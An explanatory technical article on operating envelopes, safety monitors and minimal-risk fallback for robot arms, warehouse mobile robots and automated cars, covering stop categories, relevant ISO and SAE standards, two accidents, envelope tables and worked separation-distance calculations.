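# Operating-envelope monitoring and minimal-risk fallback in robot cells, warehouse fleets and road vehicles

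## What an operating envelope and a fallback state are

An autonomous machine's operating envelope is the set of stated conditions it is designed to work under, such as a particular floor or road, certain people nearby or none, a load below some weight, and working brakes and sensors. If one of these conditions stops holding, the machine has to detect the change and enter a fallback state, in which it is unlikely to hurt anyone. Robot arms in factories, driverless vehicles in warehouses and automated cars on public roads all have equipment to do this, but their builders work to different standards and start from different assumptions about what a stop achieves.

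In a factory, a robot arm usually works inside a cell, an area behind fences with interlocked gates or behind sensors such as light curtains and safety mats. Opening the gate or breaking the light beam sends a signal to the robot's controller, which is meant to stop the arm before the worker can reach it. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual from the US workplace safety regulator, describes an accident in which a worker got into a robot's space during automatic operation and the arm pinned the worker against a post. One possible cause OSHA lists is guarding that let someone in without triggering a stop.

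A mobile robot in a warehouse aisle has no fence, so laser scanners on the robot monitor an area around it, called the protective field. The robot stops when the scanners detect something wider than about 70 mm inside the field. According to *Field switching and Personnel detection*, an instruction page from the warehouse robot maker MiR, the field grows when the robot speeds up or carries a load, and bends into turns. The robot starts driving again by itself once the field has been clear for two seconds. The field does not account for feet, so MiR tells its customers to have everyone in the area wear safety shoes.

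On 23 January 2026, a child came out from behind a tall SUV in Santa Monica, California, into the path of an automated Waymo car. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit the child, who stood up and walked to the sidewalk. The car stayed where it was, then moved to the side of the road and waited until police let it go. CBS News reported minor injuries and a continuing federal investigation.

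### The envelope, the exit and the monitor

For road vehicles, the operating envelope is called the operational design domain (ODD). The term comes from J3016, a document by the engineering association SAE International that defines the vocabulary of automated driving. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, quote its definition of an ODD as the conditions under which a driving system "is specifically designed to function". These can include weather, geography, time of day, and the presence or absence of certain kinds of traffic.

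An envelope exit is the moment when at least one condition stops holding, whether or not the machine detects it. The envelope of a fenced cell in automatic operation requires that no one be inside, so the worker's first step into the cell is an exit. In the warehouse, the envelope allows people in the aisle but not inside the protective field. City streets have pedestrians, some of whom run out from behind parked cars, and nothing in Waymo's account suggests that the car in Santa Monica ever left its ODD. It braked as part of ordinary driving. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the current J3016, counts crash avoidance among the functions of any system that performs the whole driving task.

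A monitor is a device or program that checks whether a running machine is still within its operating envelope and triggers a fallback if it is not. The fallback is what the machine then does, from slowing down to cutting its own power. A monitor that fails to trigger a fallback after the machine leaves the envelope has made a missed exit, as the safeguards may have done when the arm pinned the worker against the post. A false stop is an unnecessary halt, such as when dust in the scanner's beam stops a robot in an empty aisle.

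The operating envelope includes conditions other than the presence of people, and the robot's ability to stop in time may depend on them. MiR's *Safety functions overview* guarantees that the robot will stop inside its protective field only if the load, its centre of mass, its inertia and the friction of the floor are within specification. On a wet floor, the scanner may detect a person correctly and the robot may still slide into them.

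### Stops and stop categories

A safeguard triggers a protective stop automatically, whereas a person triggers an emergency stop, normally with a red button. An ABB safety manual, reproduced in ManualsLib's *Robot stopping functions*, calls the emergency stop a complementary measure and rules it out as a substitute for safeguards. The button works only if somebody notices the danger in time and can reach it.

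IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three stop categories by how the machine comes to rest. The *Glossary* from Universal Robots, which makes robot arms, describes each category as it applies to an arm.

- Category 0 removes power at once. Every joint brakes as fast as it can, and the arm may leave its programmed path while it does so.
- Category 1 keeps the power on until the arm has come to rest along its programmed path, and then removes it.
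- Category 2 also brings the arm to a controlled stop but leaves the power on. The arm holds its position while a safety function checks that it stays still.

A Category 2 stop lets work resume sooner and, as OSHA notes, causes less wear on the electrical hardware. But the motors stay powered near a person, so the standstill needs monitoring.

The same trigger can lead to different stop categories. In Universal Robots' *Safety FAQ*, an emergency stop is category 1 and a light curtain triggers a category 2 stop. On MiR's mobile robot, the emergency stop is category 0, with spring-applied brakes. The ABB manual allows category 0 or 1 for either kind of trigger. A buyer who specifies "a protective stop" without a category has therefore not settled whether the arm will hold its position under power or leave its path as it brakes.

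### Why a stopped machine may not be safe

In road vehicles, a fallback ends in the minimal risk condition. J3016 defines this as a "stable, stopped condition" to which a user or the driving system may bring the vehicle to reduce the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The movement that gets the vehicle there is the minimal risk manoeuvre. The right condition depends on the road and the fault. In an example from BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary of automated driving, a car with a minor sensor fault on a highway might pull onto the hard shoulder and brake gently. A slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar (a laser range sensor) might stop where it is.

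BSI's first definition of a minimal-risk state, from January 2020, described a state in which the likelihood of a collision "is minimised". By June of that year, BSI had replaced this with a stable, stopped condition reached "in order to reduce" the risk. The new definition sets no limit on the risk that remains, so it is weaker than the name "minimal-risk" suggests.

A safe state does have such a limit. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, define it as a state in which a system "does not pose an unreasonable risk". Risk here combines the probability of harm with its severity, and "unreasonable" implies a threshold above which the system counts as unsafe. The standards they compared disagree on how a safe state relates to a minimal risk condition. A draft of ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without any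 fault, treated the minimal risk condition as the safe state, while ISO/TR 4804, a technical report on automated driving, distinguishes the two. Stolte and colleagues also distinguish them. They define a minimal risk condition as the condition that the vehicle's safety mechanisms bring it to, where the risk may still be above the threshold. For example, a car that has stopped in a live traffic lane is stable but may be in great danger.

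Brettin and colleagues adopt this distinction because of a problem with remotely driven cars. If the radio link fails, the simplest fallback is to brake in a straight line. In earlier work, several of them simulated this on an urban road with another vehicle behind, varying how hard the first car braked and how quickly the second driver reacted. They concluded that, under the values they assumed, straight-line braking can be unsafe, which means the process of stopping can itself carry too much risk. The simulation does not give an accident rate. Because of this risk, Brettin and colleagues do not call a movement a "minimal risk manoeuvre" if it takes no account of the vehicle's surroundings.

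The same thing happens indoors with slow-moving robots. Microsoft's *Robot Safety Basics* requires steps to ensure that mobile robots do not stop where they block emergency exits, fire alarms or extinguishers. A pallet robot parked across a fire door is dangerous only if there is a fire. Whether its position is a safe state depends on the building around it, and the robot's sensors may provide no information about that.

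### Three settings compared

Several figures in the table below come from particular machines. ABB lists its IRB 1200, a small robot arm, at 52 to 54 kg, and the arm's tip goes from rest to 1 m/s in 0.06 seconds. The MiR1200 Pallet Jack weighs 750 kg unladen (MiR, 2025), and MiR advertises it for pallets of up to 1,200 kg at 1.5 m/s. Two other makers' vehicles have top speeds of 1.4 m/s (Rockwell Automation, *OTTO 1200 Technical Specifications*, 2026) and 1.7 m/s (ABB, *Flexley Stack AMR F712*). The car's mass is a round number, and the row on how often people cross the boundary is a judgement, not a count.

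| | Robot cell | Warehouse fleet | Public road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical speed | 0.25 m/s at most in manual mode with a person inside; 1 m/s and more in automatic mode | 1.4 to 1.7 m/s at most | 7.6 m/s (17 mph) in the Santa Monica case; far more on highways |
| Moving mass | About 50 kg for a small arm, base included; much more for large ones | 750 kg empty, 1,950 kg with a full load (MiR) | About 2,000 kg for a car |
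| Who may be present | Working adults with training; in a fenced cell, nobody during automatic operation | Trained staff; no public | Anyone, including children, with no training |
| How often people cross the boundary | Seldom in a fenced cell, mostly for programming and repair; routinely where person and robot share a task | Many times a shift | Continually |
| Anything following behind | No, though neighbouring machines may reach into the same space | Often: other robots, forklifts | Usually: other traffic |
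| Who can intervene | Any worker near an emergency stop button | Any worker near the robot; staff at the fleet manager, the software that assigns jobs and routes | Often nobody on board; a remote operator, if the link holds |
| Governing standards | ISO 10218:2025 | ISO 3691-4:2023; ANSI/A3 R15.08 | SAE J3016; ISO 34503 |

A fully loaded pallet jack weighs about as much as a car, but the car in Santa Monica was moving five times as fast. It therefore had about 25 times the energy and, at the same rate of braking, would need 25 times the distance to stop. A warehouse robot can keep its whole stopping path inside the field its scanners monitor, which a car often cannot do on a street lined with parked vehicles.

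The standards in the last row do different jobs.

- ISO 10218 covers industrial robots in two parts, one for the robot and one for the finished cell. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), which is Part 1, confines the series to workplaces that exclude the public. As Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, point out, the new edition drops the term "collaborative robot" in favour of "collaborative application", because the arm alone does not determine whether people can work beside it.
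- ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks and specifies how a site must prepare the zone in which they run. The scope of ISO's *Industrial trucks — Safety requirements and verification* (2023) leaves out the additional hazards of public zones, public roads and severe conditions such as freezers.
- R15.08 is the American series for industrial mobile robots. ANSI, the US standards institute, describes a division of labour: Part 1 binds the manufacturer, who must document a "specified operating environment"; Part 2 deals with installation and fleets; Part 3, new in 2026, sets out the duties of the site that uses the robots.
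- J3016 supplies definitions and six levels of driving automation, from none to full. It does not prescribe how well a vehicle must brake.
- ISO 34503 supplies terms for describing an ODD. At the border of the ODD, as Brettin and colleagues summarise it, the vehicle must begin a minimal risk manoeuvre or hand over to a person who is ready to drive.

### Two traditions

Machinery safety adds a simple, very reliable stop to a machine so that nobody has to trust its ordinary control program. That program may be long, it may contain movements that occur once a week, and somebody may have changed it yesterday. OSHA warns that one program can call another with different speeds and positions, which can surprise people nearby. The safety function works without interpreting the program, using only a sensor, some logic and a way to halt the motors. Engineers can assess how rarely these few parts fail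 dangerously, which they express as a performance level from a to e. On Universal Robots arms, two independent channels check each other so that a single fault cannot disable the stop. This method works only if stopping removes the danger, as it usually does when the machine is bolted to the floor or moves at walking pace among people who know what it is.

In ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), the international counterpart of J3016, a Level 4 feature performs the whole driving task within its ODD, including the fallback. At Level 3 a person must still be ready to take over. Cutting power to a car at speed would leave it without steering in traffic, so parts of the car have to keep working after a fault. Stolte and colleagues classify systems by how much function remains. A fail-safe system stops performing its function and enters a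 defined, safe condition. A fail-degraded system keeps its function at reduced performance, and a fail-operational one keeps it in full. Their example is an electronic steering system with two motors. If one motor fails, its own protection makes it go slack, which is fail-safe behaviour for that motor. The steering as a whole is fail-operational if the other motor can supply all the torque the car needs, and fail-degraded if it can supply only some of it but the car can still drive safely.

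The traditions overlap in places. Stolte and colleagues also describe a German research vehicle with an emergency-stop system, Safe Halt, that is separate from its normal driving software, much as a machinery engineer would have wanted. But Safe Halt relies on the normal driving software to compute an emergency path and a speed limit for each part of it, whereas a light curtain needs no such input from the robot's program.

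## Writing an envelope that a machine can check

A monitor can check a condition only if something measures it. No device can check a building against "for use in clean, well-lit warehouses", though that phrase may fairly describe where a robot works safely. An engineer has to turn "well-lit" into a range in lux, fit a sensor that measures lux, and decide what the robot does when the reading leaves the range.

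The envelope's conditions come from the safety argument, the chain of reasons for believing that the machine will not hurt anyone. *Towards an Operational Design Domain That Supports the Safety Argumentation* takes this approach to road vehicles. A vehicle's operational design domain (ODD) limits where it may drive, and so limits how much the argument has to prove, but the argument must also give a reason to believe that the vehicle will stay inside the ODD. In a warehouse, the main claim is that the robot stops before it reaches a person. This is true only if the scanner detects the person, the stop command arrives in time, the brakes work, the load stays put and the floor gives enough grip, so each of these is a condition of the envelope.

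1. Name a quantity that stands for the condition, such as the friction coefficient for grip.
2. Set the limit up to which the safety argument still holds, from a test or a calculation.
3. Name the sensor that measures the quantity while the machine is running.
4. Choose the response when the reading passes the limit: slow down, stop, refuse the job or call someone.
5. If nothing on the machine can measure the quantity, mark the condition as unsensed and name the person or site equipment responsible for it.

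Negri (2026), in *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots*, searched for such conditions more systematically. Negri, who heads a robot safety centre at Amazon Robotics, presented the work at an MIT workshop. It uses STPA, a hazard analysis that works backwards from the losses a designer wants to avoid. If the loss is an injured worker, one hazard that leads to it is a robot moving fast near people, and a speed limit of 1.0 m/s within 2 m of a person guards against that hazard. The analyst then looks for commands that would break this limit if they came late or not at all, and for events that could cause that. In one of Negri's scenarios, the staff wear yellow vests, which did not appear in the data used to train the robot's recognition software, so the robot fails to detect a person even though every part of it works. An engineer who listed only component faults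 would have missed this and left clothing out of the envelope.

### Cells, warehouses and roads

A fixed robot cell has the shortest envelope. *Introduction to Industrial Mobile Robot Safety* (Pratt, 2022) lists the guards and sensors around the cell and limits on how far each axis of the arm may move. The cell's geometry stays the same from day to day. A switch or position sensor can check most conditions, such as whether the gate is shut, which mode the operator has selected and whether each axis is within its range.

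A fixed robot endangers only people who approach it, usually because they intend to work with it, but a mobile robot carries its hazard zone with it, sometimes to workers whose work doesn't involve it. Pratt, who chaired the R15.08 committee at the time, concluded that for mobile robots the entire facility is the cell. Somebody therefore has to describe the facility, and ISO 3691-4 (ISO, 2023) does this with five kinds of zone.

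- The operating zone is the defined area in which a truck runs. Fences, floor markings, signs or the navigation system can define it.
- An operating hazard zone is a part of it where a person can be exposed to a hazard, for example where clearance is low or trucks transfer loads.
- A restricted zone is an enclosed space intended to keep out unauthorised people.
- A confined zone is an enclosed space intended to keep out everyone.
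- A public zone is open to people with no training or instruction.

The safeguards a truck needs depend on the kind of zone. Control Engineering's *Ensuring AGV safety with standards compliance* gives the example of a truck approaching a machine. In an area with people, the truck needs person detection, speed control and brake control. In a confined zone, it needs only speed control and a parking brake, to protect the equipment. A person who enters a confined zone may therefore meet a truck that cannot detect them. Safety there depends on the fence keeping people out, so the sensor that monitors this condition belongs on the gate.

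Under R15.08, the description starts from the manufacturer's specified operating environment, in which the robot can reasonably be expected to work safely. The integrator, the firm that installs the robots, may add limits and describes the deployed operating environment, including its zones. A draft of Part 2, quoted in Pratt's slides, also required this description to record limits on later changes to the building. Mirrors, glass doors and very black or reflective surfaces can distort safety sensor readings. If a manager installs a glass door a year later, the scanner may miss a person behind it, and none of the robot's readings would identify the door as the cause. Once the robots are at work, the site looks after the "current operating environment", the term used for Part 3 by A3 (2026), the association behind the series.

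For road vehicles, ISO (2023) supplies a common list of attributes in ISO 34503, under three headings.

- Scenery covers things that stay in place, such as lanes, road surfaces, junctions and signs. Traffic lights and movable bridges count as scenery too.
- Environmental conditions cover weather, particles in the air, illumination and radio connectivity.
- Dynamic elements cover other road users and the vehicle itself.

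An engineer writes the ODD as statements about these attributes. Each statement includes a condition, excludes one, or applies only when another condition holds. For example, "no rain above 5 mm an hour" is an exclusion, and "roundabouts only in daylight" is conditional. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) describes the ODD as the subset of all operating conditions that such statements pick out.

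ISO 34503 also distinguishes the ODD from two other domains. The target operational domain is the set of conditions a vehicle will meet where its owner wants to use it, and the current operational domain is the set of conditions around it now. If the target is wider than the ODD, the vehicle will sometimes reach the edge of the ODD and need a fallback. ISO accepts that no practical ODD will cover everything that can occur on the road. It excludes monitoring requirements from the standard's scope, so a developer can follow the format exactly and still have no sensor for half of the attributes. The vehicle's internal state appears only in an informative annex, so someone writing an envelope for a machine with ageing brakes and sensors has to add rows for their condition.

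### A warehouse robot among people

Negri's slides start from a short ODD: an indoor warehouse with a structured layout, speeds up to 2.0 m/s, lighting of 1,000 to 10,000 lux, people present at all times, and at most 40 robots in a zone. The baseline robot cannot detect unusual lighting or confirm that a stop command has arrived, so it cannot check every condition in its envelope.

The table below extends that ODD to ten conditions. The limits for lighting, speed near people, robot numbers, position and the stop command are Negri's targets for a design still in development. The load row uses ISO's term "actual capacity", the most a truck can carry at a given lift height and load-centre distance. The limits for floor grip and scanner signal, and most of the responses, are examples that a real site would replace with its own.

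| Condition | Limit | What measures it | Response outside the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor grip | Friction coefficient of at least 0.5 | Nothing until the wheels slip | Staff close the aisle and clean the floor |
| Lighting | 1,000 to 10,000 lux | Light sensor on the robot | Slow to 0.5 m/s within 2 seconds |
| Load | Actual capacity for that height and position | Load cell for the mass; nothing for the height of its centre | Robot refuses an overweight load; staff check how the goods are stacked |
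| Speed near people | 1.0 m/s within 2 m of a person; 0.5 m/s within 1 m | Laser scanner and wheel-speed sensor | Slow down, then protective stop |
| Training of people present | Trained staff only | Nothing on the robot | Locked doors, badges, escorts for visitors |
| Robots in the zone | At most 40 | Nothing on the robot; the fleet manager keeps count | Fleet manager holds the next robot at the boundary |
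| Position | Error below 0.2 m | Comparison of scanner readings with the map | Slow down and recalculate position |
| Map | Matches the building and the places where people work | Version number on the robot; nothing for whether the map is true | No jobs in a changed area until someone has inspected it |
| Stop command | Acknowledged within 10 ms | Timer in the sender | Resend up to three times; robot stops if the link stays silent |
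| Scanner signal | Signal-to-noise ratio of at least 30 dB | Scanner's self-test | Slow down and call maintenance |

The robot cannot check in advance whether the floor has enough grip, or whether the person ahead is a trained picker or a visitor. For the load and the map, it can check only half of each condition.

Grip limits how quickly a robot can stop. The shortest possible stopping distance is v²/(2μg), where v is the robot's speed, μ is the friction coefficient between its tyres and the floor, and g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 2.0 m/s on a floor with μ = 0.5, the distance is 0.41 m. If a spill lowers μ to 0.2, the distance rises to 1.02 m. The robot's readings just before it brakes may be the same in both cases. ISO's definition of a floor, a "level, smooth, prepared surface", includes no friction figure.

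The site could rely on staff to notice spills, or it could set the robots' speed for the most slippery floor it expects. At 1.26 m/s the robot can stop in 0.41 m even where μ is 0.2, so nobody has to detect a spill that slippery in time, but the robots work more slowly all day. The best way to handle an unsensed condition is often to set another limit in the table so that the safety argument holds for any value the condition is likely to take.

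In other rows, the sensor can miss the change that matters. In one of Negri's scenarios, the colour temperature of the lighting shifts from 4,000 to 5,500 kelvin, and the robot's recognition accuracy falls from 98.2% to 91.7% over three months. A lux reading measures only brightness, so the lighting row could stay within its limits the whole time. To catch this, the robot would need a colour measurement or a monitor for unfamiliar inputs.

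Negri's ODD allows 40 robots in a zone, but the safety argument does not support that limit unless someone has measured the delay with 40 robots running. Another scenario in the same slides involves a system designed for 20 robots, whose delay rises from 22 to 180 ms when 50 are running. A robot moving at 2.0 m/s covers 36 cm during a 180 ms delay, before it starts to brake.

### The pallet accident of 2019

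On 24 May 2019, a worker in the United States was labelling pallets beside an automated guided vehicle. Someone had changed the vehicle's software to mark a previously excluded area as "free". The vehicle carried a pallet of tile into that area, where the worker was standing, and pinned her between two pallets. A co-worker pressed the emergency stop at the back of the vehicle, but it failed. The worker went to hospital with a dislocated and fractured hip. This account comes from *Employee Dislocates And Fractures Hip When Pinned By AGV* in The Machine Record, a public register of robot incidents, and is based on OSHA's accident record 116785.015.

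The software change widened the envelope, but people still worked in the area on foot. The vehicle was following its instructions, so a monitor comparing its position with its permitted area would have detected no violation. A check of the map's version number would also have passed if the vehicle had the latest version. A sensor that detected people around the vehicle and its load might have prevented the injury, but the account contains no mention of one and no explanation of why the vehicle kept moving.

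Marking an area as free on the map takes a few seconds at a keyboard and can remove as much protection as taking down a fence. A site can treat the two changes alike by having a named person visit the area, find out who works there and when, check the clearances, and sign the change before the new map reaches any vehicle. A3 lists managing changes to the robot application and its current operating environment among the main subjects of R15.08 Part 3, which appeared almost seven years after the accident.

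### Envelopes that shrink as parts fail

The table above gives one limit for each condition, which suits a fully working robot. A robot with a degraded scanner may still be safe at a lower speed, but a fixed envelope only allows it to run normally or stop.

In *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain*, a 2018 University of Waterloo thesis, Colwell proposed changing the ODD while the vehicle is running, according to what the vehicle can still do. Colwell and colleagues call the reduced ODD a restricted operational domain. Brettin and colleagues give the example of a sensor failure that shortens a car's detection range. The car leaves the full ODD but may continue in the restricted one and perhaps finish its trip.

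Nolte, Jatzkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring*, describe the architecture in four parts.

1. Health monitors check the vehicle's components.
2. A manager program uses their results to work out which restrictions now apply to the ODD.
3. A separate monitor checks whether the vehicle is operating within the restricted domain.
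4. A supervisor selects the operating mode, which may be an emergency manoeuvre.

In a warehouse, the second part could be a simple rule. Suppose the scanner's range sets the robot's top speed, because the robot has to stop within the distance it can see. The distance it travels before braking is proportional to its speed, and its braking distance is proportional to the square of its speed. If the range halves, the safe speed falls to between 50% and 71% of its old value, depending on which distance is larger. The robot keeps working, and the fleet manager can send it to maintenance at the end of the job.

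Combined failures are harder to handle than single ones, because applying the restrictions for every failed part can be too weak when two parts back each other up. Negri requires the robot to go on detecting people if either its laser scanner or its camera fails, so each failure alone may justify only a mild restriction. If both fail, the robot can no longer detect anyone, but the two mild restrictions together would still let it drive. Ten parts that either work or do not have 1,024 combinations, and someone has to find the dangerous ones before they occur in operation.

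Colwell's proof of concept shows that the approach can be built but does not measure how much safer it makes a vehicle. According to Nolte and colleagues, the published design left to future work how the normal driving software should use the restrictions. A car that detects that its range has shortened should choose different roads and speeds well before a supervisor has to intervene. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) describes research moving in this direction, using the ODD as an input to monitoring and fallback decisions during operation. For remotely driven cars, Brettin and colleagues instead bound the envelope by the vehicle's ability to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre.

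### Envelopes derived from recorded data

Experts can usually state a range for each condition, but it is harder to write down how the conditions affect one another. In another of Negri's scenarios, 15 people and 8 robots are close together, and the total delay reaches 116 ms although each component is within its specification. Negri's target is to issue a stop command within 100 ms in 95% of cases. Neither number would look unusual in a table that listed people and robots in separate rows.

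Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, derive the envelope from recordings instead. Each record is a point whose coordinates are the measured conditions, such as speed, altitude or temperature. The method places a bell-shaped function around each recorded point, equal to 1 at the point and falling towards 0 with distance. For a new set of conditions x, it combines the values α₁(x) to α_N(x) from all N points into one score:

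α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

Two recorded points that each contribute 0.5 give a score of 0.75. Conditions count as inside the envelope if their score reaches a threshold. The developers hold back some of the records and use them to choose a threshold that wrongly excludes no more than a stated share of such conditions, for example 10%. If they also have examples of conditions that must stay outside, the method narrows the nearby functions until the score at each example is below a small limit. Because the score falls gradually, a machine could slow down as the score drops and stop only when it falls below the threshold.

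Christensen and colleagues tested the method on data for two aircraft collision-avoidance systems, one for vertical and one for horizontal manoeuvres, whose true envelopes they knew. More than 99% of the test conditions that the method accepted were inside the true envelope. But at the threshold set for 10% wrongful exclusion, it accepted only 59% of the valid conditions in the vertical case and 46% in the horizontal one. The 10% applies to new conditions that resemble the recordings, which did not cover large parts of the true envelope. On a warehouse robot, an envelope this cautious would cause many false stops.

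The method excluded dangerous gaps much better than a simpler one, the convex hull, which is the tightest shape without dents that encloses all the data. In a separate test with a forbidden region, the convex hull wrongly included 55% of the region's points. The new method included 4.2%, and 0.55% once it had examples from the region.

The method's main limit is that the derived envelope reflects where data are dense, which, as Christensen and colleagues acknowledge, may differ from where operation is safe. If a warehouse's robots have driven too fast past a blind corner for a year without hitting anyone, the envelope will include that speed at that corner unless someone labels it unsafe. Christensen and colleagues have not tested what happens when labels are wrong or when conditions change between development and use. The method can also struggle with many quantities and few records. In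 a sparse test with a fixed threshold and five quantities, half the number of rows in the warehouse table, the derived envelope overlapped the true one by less than 3% under the default settings.

An envelope built from logs can only limit conditions that were recorded, so a log without friction readings gives no friction limit. *Learning Monitorable Operational Design Domains for Assured Autonomy* describes a monitor that instead learns to predict, from a sequence of available readings, whether the system is about to leave its operational design domain (ODD). Such a monitor might detect a slippery floor from wheel-speed readings during ordinary braking, but it would have to learn that pattern from runs in which a robot slid, on a test floor or in simulation.

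## Detecting a person who is too close

The warehouse envelope above limits a robot to 1.0 m/s within 2 m of a person and to 0.5 m/s within 1 m. Whether these limits prevent a collision depends on the protective separation distance, the smallest distance from a person at which the machine can still stop before contact. If the monitor triggers a protective stop at a shorter distance, the machine may still be moving when it reaches the person.

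### The separation formula

While a robot arm is coming to a stop, the person keeps walking and the arm keeps moving. The protective separation distance S is the sum of six terms, which account for both movements and for errors in detection.

1. The person's travel is v_h × (T_r + T_s). The person walks at speed v_h during the system's reaction time T_r and the arm's stopping time T_s.
2. The robot's travel during the reaction time is v_r × T_r. The arm continues at its full speed v_r while the sensor, the controller and the brakes respond.
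3. The robot's stopping distance is v_r × T_s / 2 if the deceleration is constant, because the average speed during braking is then half the initial speed.
4. The intrusion distance C is how far a part of the body can get towards the robot before the sensor detects it. A scanner may detect a leg but miss the hand stretched out in front of it.
5. The sensor uncertainty is the possible error in the person's measured position.
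6. The robot position uncertainty is the possible error in the arm's own position.

Suppose an arm moves at 1.0 m/s towards a person who is walking at 1.6 m/s. The reaction time is 0.1 s and the stopping time 0.3 s. C is 0.85 m, and the two uncertainties are 0.10 m and 0.02 m.

S = 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) + 1.0 × 0.1 + 1.0 × 0.3 / 2 + 0.85 + 0.10 + 0.02 = 1.86 m

The arm's movement accounts for 0.25 m of this distance, the person's walking for 0.64 m and their reach for 0.85 m. Better brakes that halved the stopping time would shorten S by 0.32 m, about three quarters of it because the person would have less time to walk.

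The formula first appeared in ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification, as part of a method called speed and separation monitoring. In *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*, Marvel and Norcross say that external observer systems built into the cell do this monitoring. The current ISO 10218-2 (ISO, 2025) puts the separation distance in Annex L, which is normative, so anyone who claims to meet the standard has to follow it. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the instruction handbook must now also state the stopping distances and the number of people the application allows for.

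An engineer can also solve the formula for speed, so that the arm slows down gradually as a person approaches. Tonola, Faroni and colleagues (2025), in *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications*, give the highest permitted speed towards the person as:

v_max = √(v_h² + (a × T_r)² + 2a × (S − C)) − a × T_r − v_h

Here a is the arm's deceleration, S is the current distance to the person, and C includes the uncertainties. The arm in the example decelerates at 3.3 m/s². It may move at 1.0 m/s when the person is 1.86 m away and at 0.42 m/s at 1.4 m, and it must be stationary at 1.13 m.

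### Walking speed and reach

Values for the person's speed and reach come from ISO 13855, the general standard for positioning safeguards, which ISO (2024) revised in November 2024. Motion and Mechatronics' *Safety Standard EN ISO 13855 for the Positioning of Safeguards* (2025) lists 1.6 m/s for walking and 2.0 m/s for arm movements. If a calculation with 2.0 m/s gives a distance of more than 0.5 m, the designer may repeat it with 1.6 m/s, but the distance must still be at least 0.5 m. The example's walking speed is therefore still current.

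The standard applies only to people aged 14 and over, and it does not cover running, jumping or falling. Someone running at 3 m/s would travel 1.2 m while the example arm reacts and stops, 0.56 m more than the calculation allows.

The 2010 edition set C at 0.85 m, roughly the length of an arm, for several kinds of sensor. The 2024 edition calls C the "reaching distance" and makes it depend on the sensor and how it is mounted. For a vertical light curtain, the designer works out how far a person could reach over, through and under the detection zone and uses the largest distance, as Markus Erdorf of the sensor maker Leuze explains in Controls Drives Automation's *New guidelines for safer sensor positioning* (2025). Reaching over can add up to 1.2 m, which would raise the example distance from 1.86 m to 2.21 m. For a person walking parallel to the detection zone, as with a floor-level scanner,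 the 2024 edition gives fixed values.

The 2024 edition of ISO 13855 also adds supplements for a scanner's measurement error and for brake wear on vehicles. Where a standard for a particular kind of machine differs from ISO 13855, the machine's standard takes precedence, so Annex L applies to a robot cell.

Cameras and scanners that monitor a volume are harder to place than a light curtain. DGUV, the umbrella organisation of Germany's statutory accident insurers, found no specific instructions in ISO 13855 for positioning three-dimensional detection zones, so it adapted the standard's rules for a sensor that hangs above an industrial robot and monitors a cylindrical zone around it.

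### How a calculation can give 0.35 m

Zhang, Faris and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace*, used the same six terms to calculate a separation distance of 0.35 m. In their experiments, people and two UR5 robot arms placed small blocks on the same table. They assumed that a person approaches at 0.8 m/s and the arm at 0.3 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.08 s, a stopping time of 0.15 s, a C of 0.08 m and uncertainties of 0.02 m each.

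The table below starts from their result and replaces their assumptions with those of the example cell, one after another.

| Assumption replaced | Resulting distance |
|---|---|
| None: Zhang and colleagues' own values | 0.35 m |
| C from 0.08 to 0.85 m | 1.12 m |
| Person's speed from 0.8 to 1.6 m/s | 1.30 m |
| Reaction and stopping times to 0.1 and 0.3 s | 1.61 m |
| Robot's speed from 0.3 to 1.0 m/s | 1.78 m |
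| Sensor uncertainty from 0.02 to 0.10 m | 1.86 m |

C alone accounts for half the difference. C is small because the camera tracked 21 points on the hand itself, so an outstretched arm needed no separate allowance. This holds only while the camera can detect the hand. If the arm or a block hides the hand, the system has no other way to detect the person.

The speed of 0.8 m/s is harder to defend, since ISO 13855 uses 2.0 m/s for arm movements. The reaction time also looks short. The camera supplied hand positions 10 times a second, so the system could wait up to 0.1 s for a new reading, which is longer than the 0.08 s assumed for the controller's reaction.

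Even this short distance was hard to keep. Zhang and colleagues steered the arm with virtual springs, simulated forces that push it away from a hand. They ran five trials of over a minute at each setting. Depending on the setting, the arm spent an average of 0.5 to 4.6 seconds per trial less than 0.35 m from the hand. Some of that time may have been acceptable, because the 0.35 m applies to an arm at full speed, and under the same assumptions a stationary arm could be 0.18 m away. The trials demonstrate a way of controlling the arm, and an engineer should not copy the 0.35 m into a factory cell.

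### Protective fields on trucks

A driverless truck carries its scanner with it, so its protective field has to reach at least as far as the truck needs to stop. For a truck moving at 2 m/s with a reaction time of 0.3 s, braking at 1.5 m/s² and a margin of 0.2 m, the length is:

2 × 0.3 + 2² / (2 × 1.5) + 0.2 = 2.13 m

On a wet floor the same truck might decelerate at only 1.0 m/s² and would then need 2.8 m to stop. If the field stays at 2.13 m and a person is standing at its edge, the scanner detects the person and the brakes engage on time, but the truck still hits the person at about 1 m/s. The site could lengthen the field to 2.8 m or limit the truck to just under 1.7 m/s, a speed from which it can stop within 2.13 m even on the wet floor.

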